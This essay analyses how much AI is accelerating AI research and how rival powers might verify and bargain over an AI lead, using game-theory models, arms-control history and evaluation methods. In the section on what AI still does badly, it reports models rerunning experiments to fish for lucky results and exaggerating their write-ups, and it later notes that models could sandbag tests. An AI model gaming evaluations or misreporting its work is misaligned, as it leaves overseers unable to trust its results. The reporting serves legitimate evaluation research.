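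Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the factor was 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

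If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. With a quarter of the benefit staying with the leader, Sytsma's formula then gives about 0.14 a year. METR's low and high figures give 0.04 and 0.28. All three results are well below Sytsma's upper limit of 0.5, even though they leave out any speed-up the laggard gets from its own AI. They also equate faster progress on benchmarks with faster progress in software, which is only roughly right.

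Anthropic's public statements were less alarming than its private ones. In a report published in August, it described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Both versions were defensible, but a rival that read only the public one would have had little idea how close to two the company's estimate was.

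A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than, say, more computing power. When Anthropic filed to go public, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic already has. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

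Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is much faster than Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion, in which the extreme runs take about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold income gap. Two people who both expect an explosion can therefore differ by a factor of ten about how much time the laggard has left.

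### What AI still does badly

AI looks much less impressive in tests that ask it to do research by itself. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported a test by Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a new training method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. In that method, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

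On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both also exaggerated how new and useful their methods were in their write-ups, so a person would have had to check everything.

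The published method was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they couldn't match it either. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. So coming up with ideas is only part of the difficulty. But the test covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye expect recent models to do far better than those of a year ago.

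*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that most other tests cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. In each of its own two case studies, AI agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

METR has found a similar weakness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added more open-ended work to METR's usual tests. The models kept improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers. But METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations that the models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

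AI can speed up a laboratory without being able to run one, because people can supply the judgement it lacks. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that newer models help more with a well-defined job, though choosing which job to do might not speed up at all.

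Work that AI can't speed up could limit how fast a lead compounds. If half of a researcher's time goes to such work and the other half to coding, even instant coding would only double the researcher's output. Kwa, who works at METR, has used figures published by Anthropic to model how much faster its researchers have become. Others at METR have similar information but disagree with the model's assumptions and conclusion, so the argument over bottlenecks continues.

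Anthropic sees less of a limit. It said in June that AI had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human help, but that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research, The Decoder reports. The article also says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. The few decisions people still make could hold back everything else if they are the ones that matter most, but if they are like the decisions AI already makes, AI may soon make them too.

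### Whether the same evidence brings people together

In November 2026, METR's assessment gave many people the same new evidence at the same time, which makes it a rough test of whether shared facts bring estimates together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x. After the assessment, many people revised their views towards faster progress, while Mowshowitz, who had expected roughly a doubling, hardly changed his.

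Estimates of the present speed-up moved closer together, partly because METR used scores from models that Anthropic had not released. Those scores made it hard to argue that there had been a single jump when Mythos appeared and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz notes that someone could argue this from the public models alone.

This was not a controlled experiment, and nobody recorded a full set of forecasts before and after. People who change their minds are also more likely to write about it than those who don't. Most of the people involved trust METR and follow the same debates. Officials in Beijing would have more reason to suspect that an American company had let an American evaluator publish a flattering number.

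People who agreed about what AI can do now also still disagreed about how fast it would improve. Mowshowitz thinks full self-improvement could be less than a year away on a simple extrapolation, and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. A few weeks earlier, Owen and Bye had called AI "far from automating AI R&D". Newsroom America reports that after METR's later tests, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models still fell short on open-ended work. One side looks mainly at the trend and the other at the tasks AI still fails, and each can explain the other's evidence.

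### How much of this is open disagreement

Some of the disagreement about growth clearly comes from secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions help Anthropic keep more of its speed-up, but they also prevent a rival from checking how large the speed-up is. The laggard, in turn, knows better than the leader how much it has copied.

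But METR saw the redacted evidence and still couldn't narrow the factor further than about 1.3 to 3. It says that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. If the people with the best access can't agree on how fast research is going now, two governments with the same files probably wouldn't agree on how fast it will go in 2030.

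Suppose the leader and the laggard agreed that AI has doubled the leader's research speed and will go on doing so. If the leader expects to keep 75% of the benefit, Sytsma's formula puts its technology about 14 times further ahead of the laggard's after five years. If the laggard expects the leader to keep only 5%, the factor is 1.2. They would also have to agree on whether a 14-fold advantage could overcome a nuclear deterrent. After reading the published arguments, one careful reader puts the chance above 50% and another puts it below 10%. Most of the disagreement about how a lead compounds, and about whether it ends in dominance, would therefore probably remain even if both sides shared their secrets. Secrets account for more of the disagreement about how fast the leader is moving today.

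## What verified disclosure can prove and what it does to the terms

In verified disclosure, one side releases information about its AI in a form the other can check. This could remove the part of the disagreement that comes from secrets. If checking were free and complete, no treaty would need to require disclosure, because a side that stayed silent would look weak.

### When silence looks like weakness

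Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a monopolist who sells apples in boxes that hold up to 100. Buyers can count the apples after the sale, so the seller can't lie, but he can say as little as he likes. If he says a box holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty. His best policy is therefore to state the exact number, a result economists call unravelling.

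The same reasoning applies to a leader that can prove its strength. Suppose the leader could be strong, middling or weak, with decisiveness of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5, and the laggard thinks each is equally likely. The leader names the terms, and each side would lose 10 without a deal.

| Leaders that disclose | Laggard's estimate for a silent leader | Most a silent leader can get |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 80 |
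| Strong | 0.6 | 70 |
| Strong and middling | 0.5 | 60 |

If every kind of leader stays silent, the laggard concedes at most 80, the average across the kinds. A strong leader can get 100 with proof, so it discloses. The laggard then infers that a silent leader is middling or weak, and lowers its limit to 70. A middling leader can get 80 with proof, so it discloses too. Any leader that is still silent must be weak, and the laggard concedes only 60.

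Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but can't falsify it. The buyer assumes that anything missing is bad news, a response Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism."

### Why AI developers can stay silent

Unravelling needs claims that people can check with almost no effort. Anyone can count apples, but Grossman notes that nobody can easily check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because it isn't clear what "best" means. A leader's claim that its AI can break into a particular program is easy to check, like the number of apples, but a claim that its AI will soon transform research is hard to check for the same reason as the doctor's.

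Buyers must also know that the seller knows what is in the box. AI developers often don't know what their models can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw when researchers first tested it. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. If a leader may not know what its model can do, the laggard can't treat the leader's silence as an admission of weakness.

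Milgrom's basic model assumes that the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom himself calls this condition extreme, and it is the one that fails most clearly for AI. A laboratory can prove that one model passed a test, but it has no comparable way to prove that it owns no better model or that it has reported every failed attempt. A model that usually fails will probably succeed at least once if the laboratory runs it often enough, and a laggard that sees only that success can't tell the model from one that nearly always succeeds.

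Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to look at only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, but the buyer knows how many there were to choose from and can allow for the selection. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment and can then run more in private and report only some of the results. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many more the sender could run, and the sender would be tempted to pick among them, the sender can't do as well as it would if it could rule out private experiments. A leader could therefore gain by giving up the chance to choose its own evidence, for instance by letting the laggard set the test and watch every attempt.

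Unravelling also assumes that everyone wants to look strong. A leader that fears sabotage may prefer to look weak, so if it stays silent, the laggard can't tell whether it has nothing to show or is hiding its strength.

### What proof does to the terms

Even if proof were free and complete, a strong leader might not bother with it. In the earlier example, the laggard makes a single offer to a leader that may be strong or weak. Without proof, the laggard offers 40 and gets 30 on average. With proof, it offers 80 to a strong leader and 40 to a weak one, both accept, and its average rises to 40. But the strong leader still gets 80, the same as it would have had without a deal.

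Ali, Kleiner and Zhang study this problem in general in *From Design to Disclosure* (2024). In one of their examples, a buyer can prove to a monopolist how much she values a product, and the monopolist then sets the price. If she proves the exact figure, the monopolist charges that amount and she gains nothing from the purchase. When the side that receives the information also sets the terms, unravelling need not happen, and outcomes in their model can range from full disclosure to none.

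A strong leader gains from proof only if it has some say over the terms. The table shows the outcome if the leader can secure a share of the bargaining range, which runs from 80 to 100 for a strong leader and from 40 to 60 for a weak one.

| Situation | Strong leader gets | Weak leader gets | Laggard's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof, laggard names the terms | 80, with no deal | 40 | 30 |
| Proof, laggard names the terms | 80 | 40 | 40 |
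| Proof, leader gets a quarter of the range | 85 | 45 | 35 |
| Proof, they split the range evenly | 90 | 50 | 30 |

Proof adds 10 to the average total because half of all talks would fail without it, and it prevents those failures. If the leader gets a quarter of the range, the two sides share this gain. The laggard should therefore be willing to promise a proven strong leader 85. But after seeing the proof it would be tempted to offer 80, and the leader, expecting this, may not disclose. The two sides would have to agree on the formula for the terms before the inspection.

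A vague proof can serve a leader better than an exact one. This can happen in the earlier example with three kinds of leader if the laggard names the terms. If strong and middling leaders both prove only that their decisiveness is at least 0.7, the laggard can offer 60, which the strong leaders will reject, or 80, which both kinds will accept. The laggard averages 20 either way, so it has no reason to risk the lower offer. An offer of 80 gives the middling leader 20 more than it would have received by proving its exact strength.

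Proof narrows the terms in dispute without shrinking the bargaining range that the facts allow. Before the proof, the two sides could argue about anything from 40, the least a weak leader would accept, to 100, the most the laggard would concede to a strong one. Afterwards they can argue about only 20 points, which still equals their combined losses if bargaining fails. A weak leader may no longer be able to exploit a laggard that overestimated it, but the two can still reach a deal.

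They can still fail to agree on where in the range to settle. Torges quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who thought that negotiators who know the range from the start immediately turn to tactics for getting the end that favors them. Those who don't know it have more reason to explore and are less likely to end up in a long stalemate, though they may miss some of the possible gains. This is a reason to agree on a rule for dividing the range, such as an even split, before anyone discloses.

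### Ways to prove a capability

Rivals could use several kinds of proof, which differ in what they show and who gets to see it.

| Method | What it can show | Who learns the result | What else may leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests by state institutes | What a model did on agreed tasks | Both institutes, and the public if they publish | Test questions and ways to draw out dangerous abilities |
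| Secret tests in sealed hardware | A score on tasks the developer never saw | The parties, as they agree beforehand | Model or questions, if the seal fails |
| Outside evaluators with deep access | Unreleased models and research records | The evaluators, and others after redaction | Trade secrets, through the evaluators |
| Government access before release | What a finished model can do | The developer's own government | Unreleased results, through officials |
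| Accounting for computing power | How many chips a side has, and perhaps how it uses them | Inspectors or foreign intelligence | Locations and other uses of data centres |
| Cryptographic proof | A score that a fixed model earned | Anyone who receives the proof | The model's design |

Two allies' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, have already tested Kimi K3 together, though the model's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Kimi K3 was a third country's released product, so neither government had to reveal its own side's secrets. For a handoff, American and Chinese testers would have to examine each other's best models.

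Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the two institutes should give to an international network of similar bodies. Testing standards and general software are safe to share. The institutes should decide case by case whether to share test results for released models, because the details could reveal company secrets or help someone misuse a model. Access to unreleased models, and test results from them, should stay out of the network by default, though those results would matter most in bargaining over a lead.

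*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) also finds that some joint work is much safer than the rest. Tests of whether a model could help build biological or nuclear weapons can expose national secrets. Shared protocols and research into verification methods are better suited to rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear limits in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped them make progress on arms control. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected between Washington and Beijing would be a similar start, although it would not show who is ahead.

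**Secret tests in sealed hardware.** A developer doesn't want to give its weights to a rival's testers, and the testers don't want to reveal their questions, because the developer could train on them. Both could keep their secrets by running the test in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a test works. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of all the software it is running. Each side compares this with the fingerprint of software it has inspected, and sends its weights or questions only if the two match. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. Each side can also hide parts of its own code if those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.

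Trask and colleagues ran a pilot in which Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered private safety questions from MLCommons, an industry body that runs benchmarks, and from Singapore's AI safety institute. They believe this was the first use of the technology to protect both a company's valuable model and another organisation's closed benchmark. A 2024 trial had tested GPT-2, a small, old model, on five rows of data. The method has advanced considerably in two years, but a light commercial model is still an easier case than a laboratory's most closely guarded one.

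The seal depends on trusting the companies behind it, because the cloud company and the chipmaker could break it by working together, and some of the lowest layers of software are closed to inspection. In the pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so Beijing would have to believe that none of them would help Washington. Washington would have the same worry about Chinese hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical access can often make up for immature technology. The two sides might therefore both guard the machine while the test runs, though guards can't see inside a chip.

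*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a related prototype, which its developers tried on Meta's Llama 3.1. The prototype publishes signed results in a public registry, and users can check that the model they are talking to passed the audit. In a handoff, a record like this could help the new body check that the weights it received are the ones the leader tested.

Cryptographic proof can verify a model's score without depending on a chipmaker. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the questions, and the developer runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights earned the reported score. Because the weights were fixed before the questions were chosen, the developer can't train on the questions or swap in a different model.

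The auditor learns nothing about the weights beyond what the score implies, but must know the model's architecture, which many laboratories keep secret. The developer sees the questions, so the auditor needs new ones each time. The proof also covers a simplified copy of the model that uses whole numbers.

The proof took 41 to 59 seconds to produce for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and less than half a second to check. These times are based on measurements of the main components, for texts of only 512 tokens. In the simulated network attack that the British and American institutes used, a model could go through 100 million tokens, nearly 200,000 times as many. For now, cryptography is much closer to proving that a small model answers exam questions well than that a frontier model can break into a network.

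**Outside evaluators.** METR's assessment of Anthropic produced the kind of evidence a lagging rival would most like to see, but the rival sees only the redacted version and has to trust an American evaluator. A team with members from both countries might be more convincing, but Anthropic would probably show that team less information.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This could help with a handoff from a laboratory to its own government, since officials would know more about what they were bargaining for. It would do little for a bargain with Beijing, which wouldn't see what US officials learned, and if anything it would give Washington more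 private information. The framework would also miss any model that a laboratory uses internally and never plans to release.

**Accounting for computing power.** Outsiders can already estimate the size of a rival's data centres, and inspectors could check those estimates on site. But Scher and Thiergart say that many of the ideal tools for verifying AI agreements don't exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, finds that researchers have proposed many methods but have said little about how to combine them to offset each other's weaknesses.

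Rivals could also combine shared inspections with their own intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, and a joint technical body would share everything it learned with both. The International Atomic Energy Agency has benefited from a similar combination, with member states providing satellite images and documents that helped it deal with Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment.

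### What a demonstration leaves open

A successful test proves that a model has at least a certain level of capability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says that AI evaluators widely accept this, and that a claim that a model can't do something is only as good as the testers' efforts to make it do so. Barnett and Thiergart think more testing of the usual kind can't solve this problem, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best performance out of a model. More training or better tools may always reveal new capabilities. A model could also deliberately underperform without its developer's knowledge.

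Two honest demonstrations therefore don't establish how far the leader is ahead of the laggard, and neither do two released models. Suppose the leader's best demonstrated model is six months ahead of the laggard's, and each side is hiding another four months of progress but assumes the other is hiding nothing. The leader thinks it is ten months ahead, while the laggard thinks it is two months behind. If each month adds 0.04 to decisiveness, as in the earlier illustration, their estimates differ by 0.32. With costs of 10 each, that difference is enough to prevent a deal, even though both demonstrations were genuine.

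This is less of a problem if both sides care only about the terms. Each then wants to look strong, so each has reason to demonstrate its best model, and it only needs to prove a minimum level. The problem is greater if a side has other reasons to keep a model secret, such as fear of copying or attack. It also arises if the deal requires someone to stop building AI, because the others then need to know that nothing stronger exists.

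A tie is hard to interpret for similar reasons. *What Lies Beyond Perception* builds on an argument that a judge comparing what two observers perceive can certify that their perceptions differ but not that they are the same. Tests of AI have the same weakness. A task that only one of two models can solve shows a difference between them in that setting, but if both get full marks, the leader may still be far ahead on something the test didn't cover.

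Even a high score may overstate a model's ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that benchmarks resemble the tasks developers train their models on and omit many of the complications of real work. A model that always guesses can score better on a multiple-choice medical exam but be worse at helping a doctor. Standard tests can also underestimate a model that gets stuck on an irrelevant obstacle, such as a website's check for robots. A few long, realistic tasks, with a person on hand to clear such obstacles, would better indicate the most a model can do. Rivals who wanted to prove their strength would do well to include some, though even these would establish only a minimum.

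Of the methods here, only accounting for computing power gives some idea of a country's maximum capability. If inspectors could establish how many chips the country had, they could work out the largest training run it could have completed by a given date. This wouldn't set a precise limit on capability because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation. It would still help rule out the most extreme fears, because a lagging country with 10,000 chips couldn't have trained a model that needed a million chips for months, even if it had a secret method.

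### Measuring how fast the lead grows

A snapshot of today's models doesn't show whether a lead will compound. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can't reliably forecast what future models will do, partly because a breakthrough can bring new abilities without the expected warning signs. Tests could, however, show how fast each side has improved so far.

Cryptographic commitments might help measure the gap. If both sides published a dated commitment to their best model every three months, they could later prove how each of those models scored on new questions. Neither could substitute a different model after seeing the questions. Each side would then have a series of scores produced by one method, which existing estimates of the gap mostly lack. This isn't yet practical for frontier models, and a laboratory could still commit to a model weaker than its best.

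Even a good series of measurements would leave a lot of room for disagreement. Suppose the measured gap grew from six months to seven over a year, a growth rate of about 0.15 a year. If the second figure could be wrong by a month in either direction, the rate could be anything from zero to 0.29, so the lead might not be growing at all, or it might be on course to double in less than two and a half years. Several more years of data would narrow this range, but the leader and the laggard may not have that much time.

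Experiments on research speed, like METR's pilot with a fixed task, could give faster answers. A laggard could choose the task and watch the leader's staff attempt it with their best internal model and with an older one. The test would reveal little about how the model works, and repeating it every few months would show whether the speed-up was growing. But it would only cover work that fits into a fixed task, and the bottleneck argument is mostly about other kinds of work.

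The hardest quantity to measure is how much of its speed-up the leader keeps after rivals have copied the rest. The leader and the laggard could learn a lot about this by comparing when the leader invented a method with when the laggard started using it. But the laggard would have to admit what it had copied, and the leader would have to describe methods the laggard might not have discovered.

Grossman suggests warranties instead for qualities that are too expensive to check in advance. A car maker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which anyone can observe. Votes that depend on how well the leader's later models perform would work the same way. But no warranty could cover the claim that the lead would have become decisive, because once the leader has handed over control, nobody will find out how the race would have ended.

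### Inspections that show too much

The more an inspection reveals, the more a rival might be able to exploit. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. An agreement has to be transparent enough for each side to catch the other cheating, and secure enough that what the inspectors learn doesn't give their own side too great a military advantage.

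Their model shows how much monitoring a deal needs. To apply it to a handoff, suppose the leader has handed over control but could start a hidden project to regain its lead. The project would succeed within a year with probability s, and if it didn't, monitoring would catch it with probability d. It costs k. Success would bring a gain of G over being caught and punished, and either success or discovery would end the deal, which is worth R to the leader. Leaving out the model's discount for delay, the leader has no reason to cheat if:

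(s + d(1 − s))R ≥ sG − k

Suppose R is 20, G is 40 and k is 2. If the project has a 30% chance of success, monitoring has to catch at least 29% of failed attempts. If the chance is 40%, monitoring has to catch at least 50%. A country that is better at AI therefore needs closer monitoring, because its secret projects are more likely to succeed.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring revealed only whether someone was cheating, some level of it would always make a deal possible, even if a cheat could gain a great advantage very quickly. Deals fail in the model because inspectors see other things too. Above a certain level of openness, the monitoring side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. If that level is lower than the one required to catch cheating, no level of inspection makes a deal possible.

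Their cases suggest this has happened repeatedly. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it thought the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the rest of the world, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

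Cold War agreements followed a similar pattern. Most of them limited weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. Both sides accepted inspections in rare cases where they thought the risk was small, as with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman chose these examples, so the examples don't show how often the trade-off decides the outcome. But the arms races in them account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

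By their criteria, some parts of AI are easy to monitor and others are difficult. A giant data centre, like a battleship, is large, slow to build and visible from above. Algorithms are small, quick to copy and useful for civilian purposes, so inspectors would have to look much more closely. The danger of inspection also depends on what other secrets are in the same place. A data centre that holds the model under inspection may also hold its successor, customers' private data and military work.

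The proposed treaty under which a joint body would pass everything to both governments would make cheating hard to hide but do little to protect those other secrets. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over one another's territory, had stronger safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues write that the observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only agreed sensors of limited resolution, or could supply the aircraft itself. AI inspectors could accept similar limits, such as learning only whether a score was above or below an agreed level.

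Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs could therefore be valuable even if they measured capability no better than an ordinary test, because they reveal less other information. They reduce the trade-off but don't eliminate it. Thurnherr warns that leaked test results could point a competitor towards research it wouldn't otherwise have thought promising. A rival could also learn from a low score where to attack.

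### Disclosure with conditions attached

The leader might be willing to reveal more if the laggard first bound itself not to exploit what it learned. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with an example in which two countries bargain over territory. The country that receives the offer knows whether its army is strong or weak. It also has a vulnerable spot in one of two places. Its opponent doesn't know which, and won't risk a sneak attack because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Inspectors judging the army's strength would also find the vulnerable spot, so a strong country refuses the inspection. If its opponent thinks it is probably weak, the opponent makes a low offer and they go to war.

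The same could happen with AI. Suppose proof of strength would raise a leader's terms from 80 to 90, but the inspection would also reveal a training method whose secrecy is worth 15 to the leader. The leader refuses the inspection and the talks fail, although both sides would have preferred a deal that kept the method secret.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side submit a commitment that can depend on the other's. In effect, the leader would commit to disclose only if the laggard commits to disclose in return, leave the weak point alone and accept the agreed terms. If the laggard submits anything else, it learns nothing and is punished. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this can support any outcome the two sides could jointly bring about, as long as each gets at least what it could secure for itself while the other was punishing it. That includes every such outcome in which neither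 side could do better without the other doing worse. An unconditional offer to disclose can't do this, because a side that has already revealed its weak point has nothing left to withhold.

The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes the two sides would choose, so they would still have to bargain over the terms. It also assumes commitments that nobody can break. DiGiovanni and Clifton have in mind advanced computer programs that can read each other's code, and acknowledge that current systems can't do this. Governments are even further from it, because if a president signs a promise not to use what inspectors learn, the other side can't check whether the president intends to keep it.

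A secure enclave can already impose a modest version of these conditions, because each side can check what the software will do before sending anything. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each sends a figure to the enclave, which announces who has more and deletes the rest. A leader and a laggard could similarly send their best models and secret tests, and have the enclave announce only the terms produced by an agreed formula. The laggard would not learn the leader's training methods or any weak point it could exploit. But a laboratory that didn't fully trust the hardware might send its second-best model, and the terms would then reflect an inaccurate measure of the gap between the two sides.

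## When disclosure provokes racing or preventive action

Even honest, verified disclosure can do harm if no deal follows. A rival that learns exactly how far behind it is may cut corners to catch up, or attack before the lead becomes decisive.

### How knowing more can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster for everyone.

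Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader takes every precaution, the laggard can win by lowering its own safety below 0.7. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, where overtaking it is no longer worth the risk because the laggard would have to build an AI that was certain to fail. The chance of disaster is then 70%. With a lead of 0.8, the leader could keep its safety at 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20%.

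If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes risks because it is probably behind, while a strong team can be careful and still probably win. The winner is therefore reckless only if all the teams are weak. If teams also know each other's capabilities, two strong teams will take risks too when they are closely matched.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't know their own capability. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

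| Enmity | Largest possible capability (μ) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Seeing the rival's capability can double the risk at full enmity, but it can also lower the risk when enmity is weaker, as in the last row. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information in some situations and keep it secret in others. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach an agreement, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a handoff.

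### Close rivals and distant ones

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption, because research involves luck. In their model, two states each have a capability x and choose a level of safety s, which leaves a performance of k = x − s. The first state wins with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the usual mathematical constant, and m sets how much a performance lead raises the chance of winning. If m is zero, each side has a 50% chance. A performance lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time when m is 5, 73% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues call m "decisiveness", but in the earlier examples that word meant the chance that today's lead ends in lasting dominance.

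In this model, public knowledge of both states' capabilities can make them more or less careful, depending on the gap between them. If the gap is large, the laggard sees that cutting safety won't help it catch up, and the leader sees that it can be careful without losing its lead. If the gap is small, each state sees that slightly less safety could put it ahead, so both keep cutting it. When capabilities are private, the states can't react to the gap, and the main danger comes from weak states that take risks with safety because they are probably behind.

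The second effect outweighs the first only when m is high. In the paper's main illustration, where capability runs from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above 6. When m is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins about 95%, so public knowledge can be riskier even if a small lead doesn't guarantee a win. But the extra danger doesn't keep growing with m. If the better performance always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of just under 50% whether knowledge is public or private.

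Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. In the late 1950s the United States believed it was far behind in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that factories were turning them out "like sausages", and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information might have prevented this race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so learning that it was ahead evidently did not make it stop.

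The launch of Sputnik in 1957 is a better fit. President Eisenhower did not make speed a priority for the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union had publicly shown what it could do. The first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate how the model could apply, so they do not test it.

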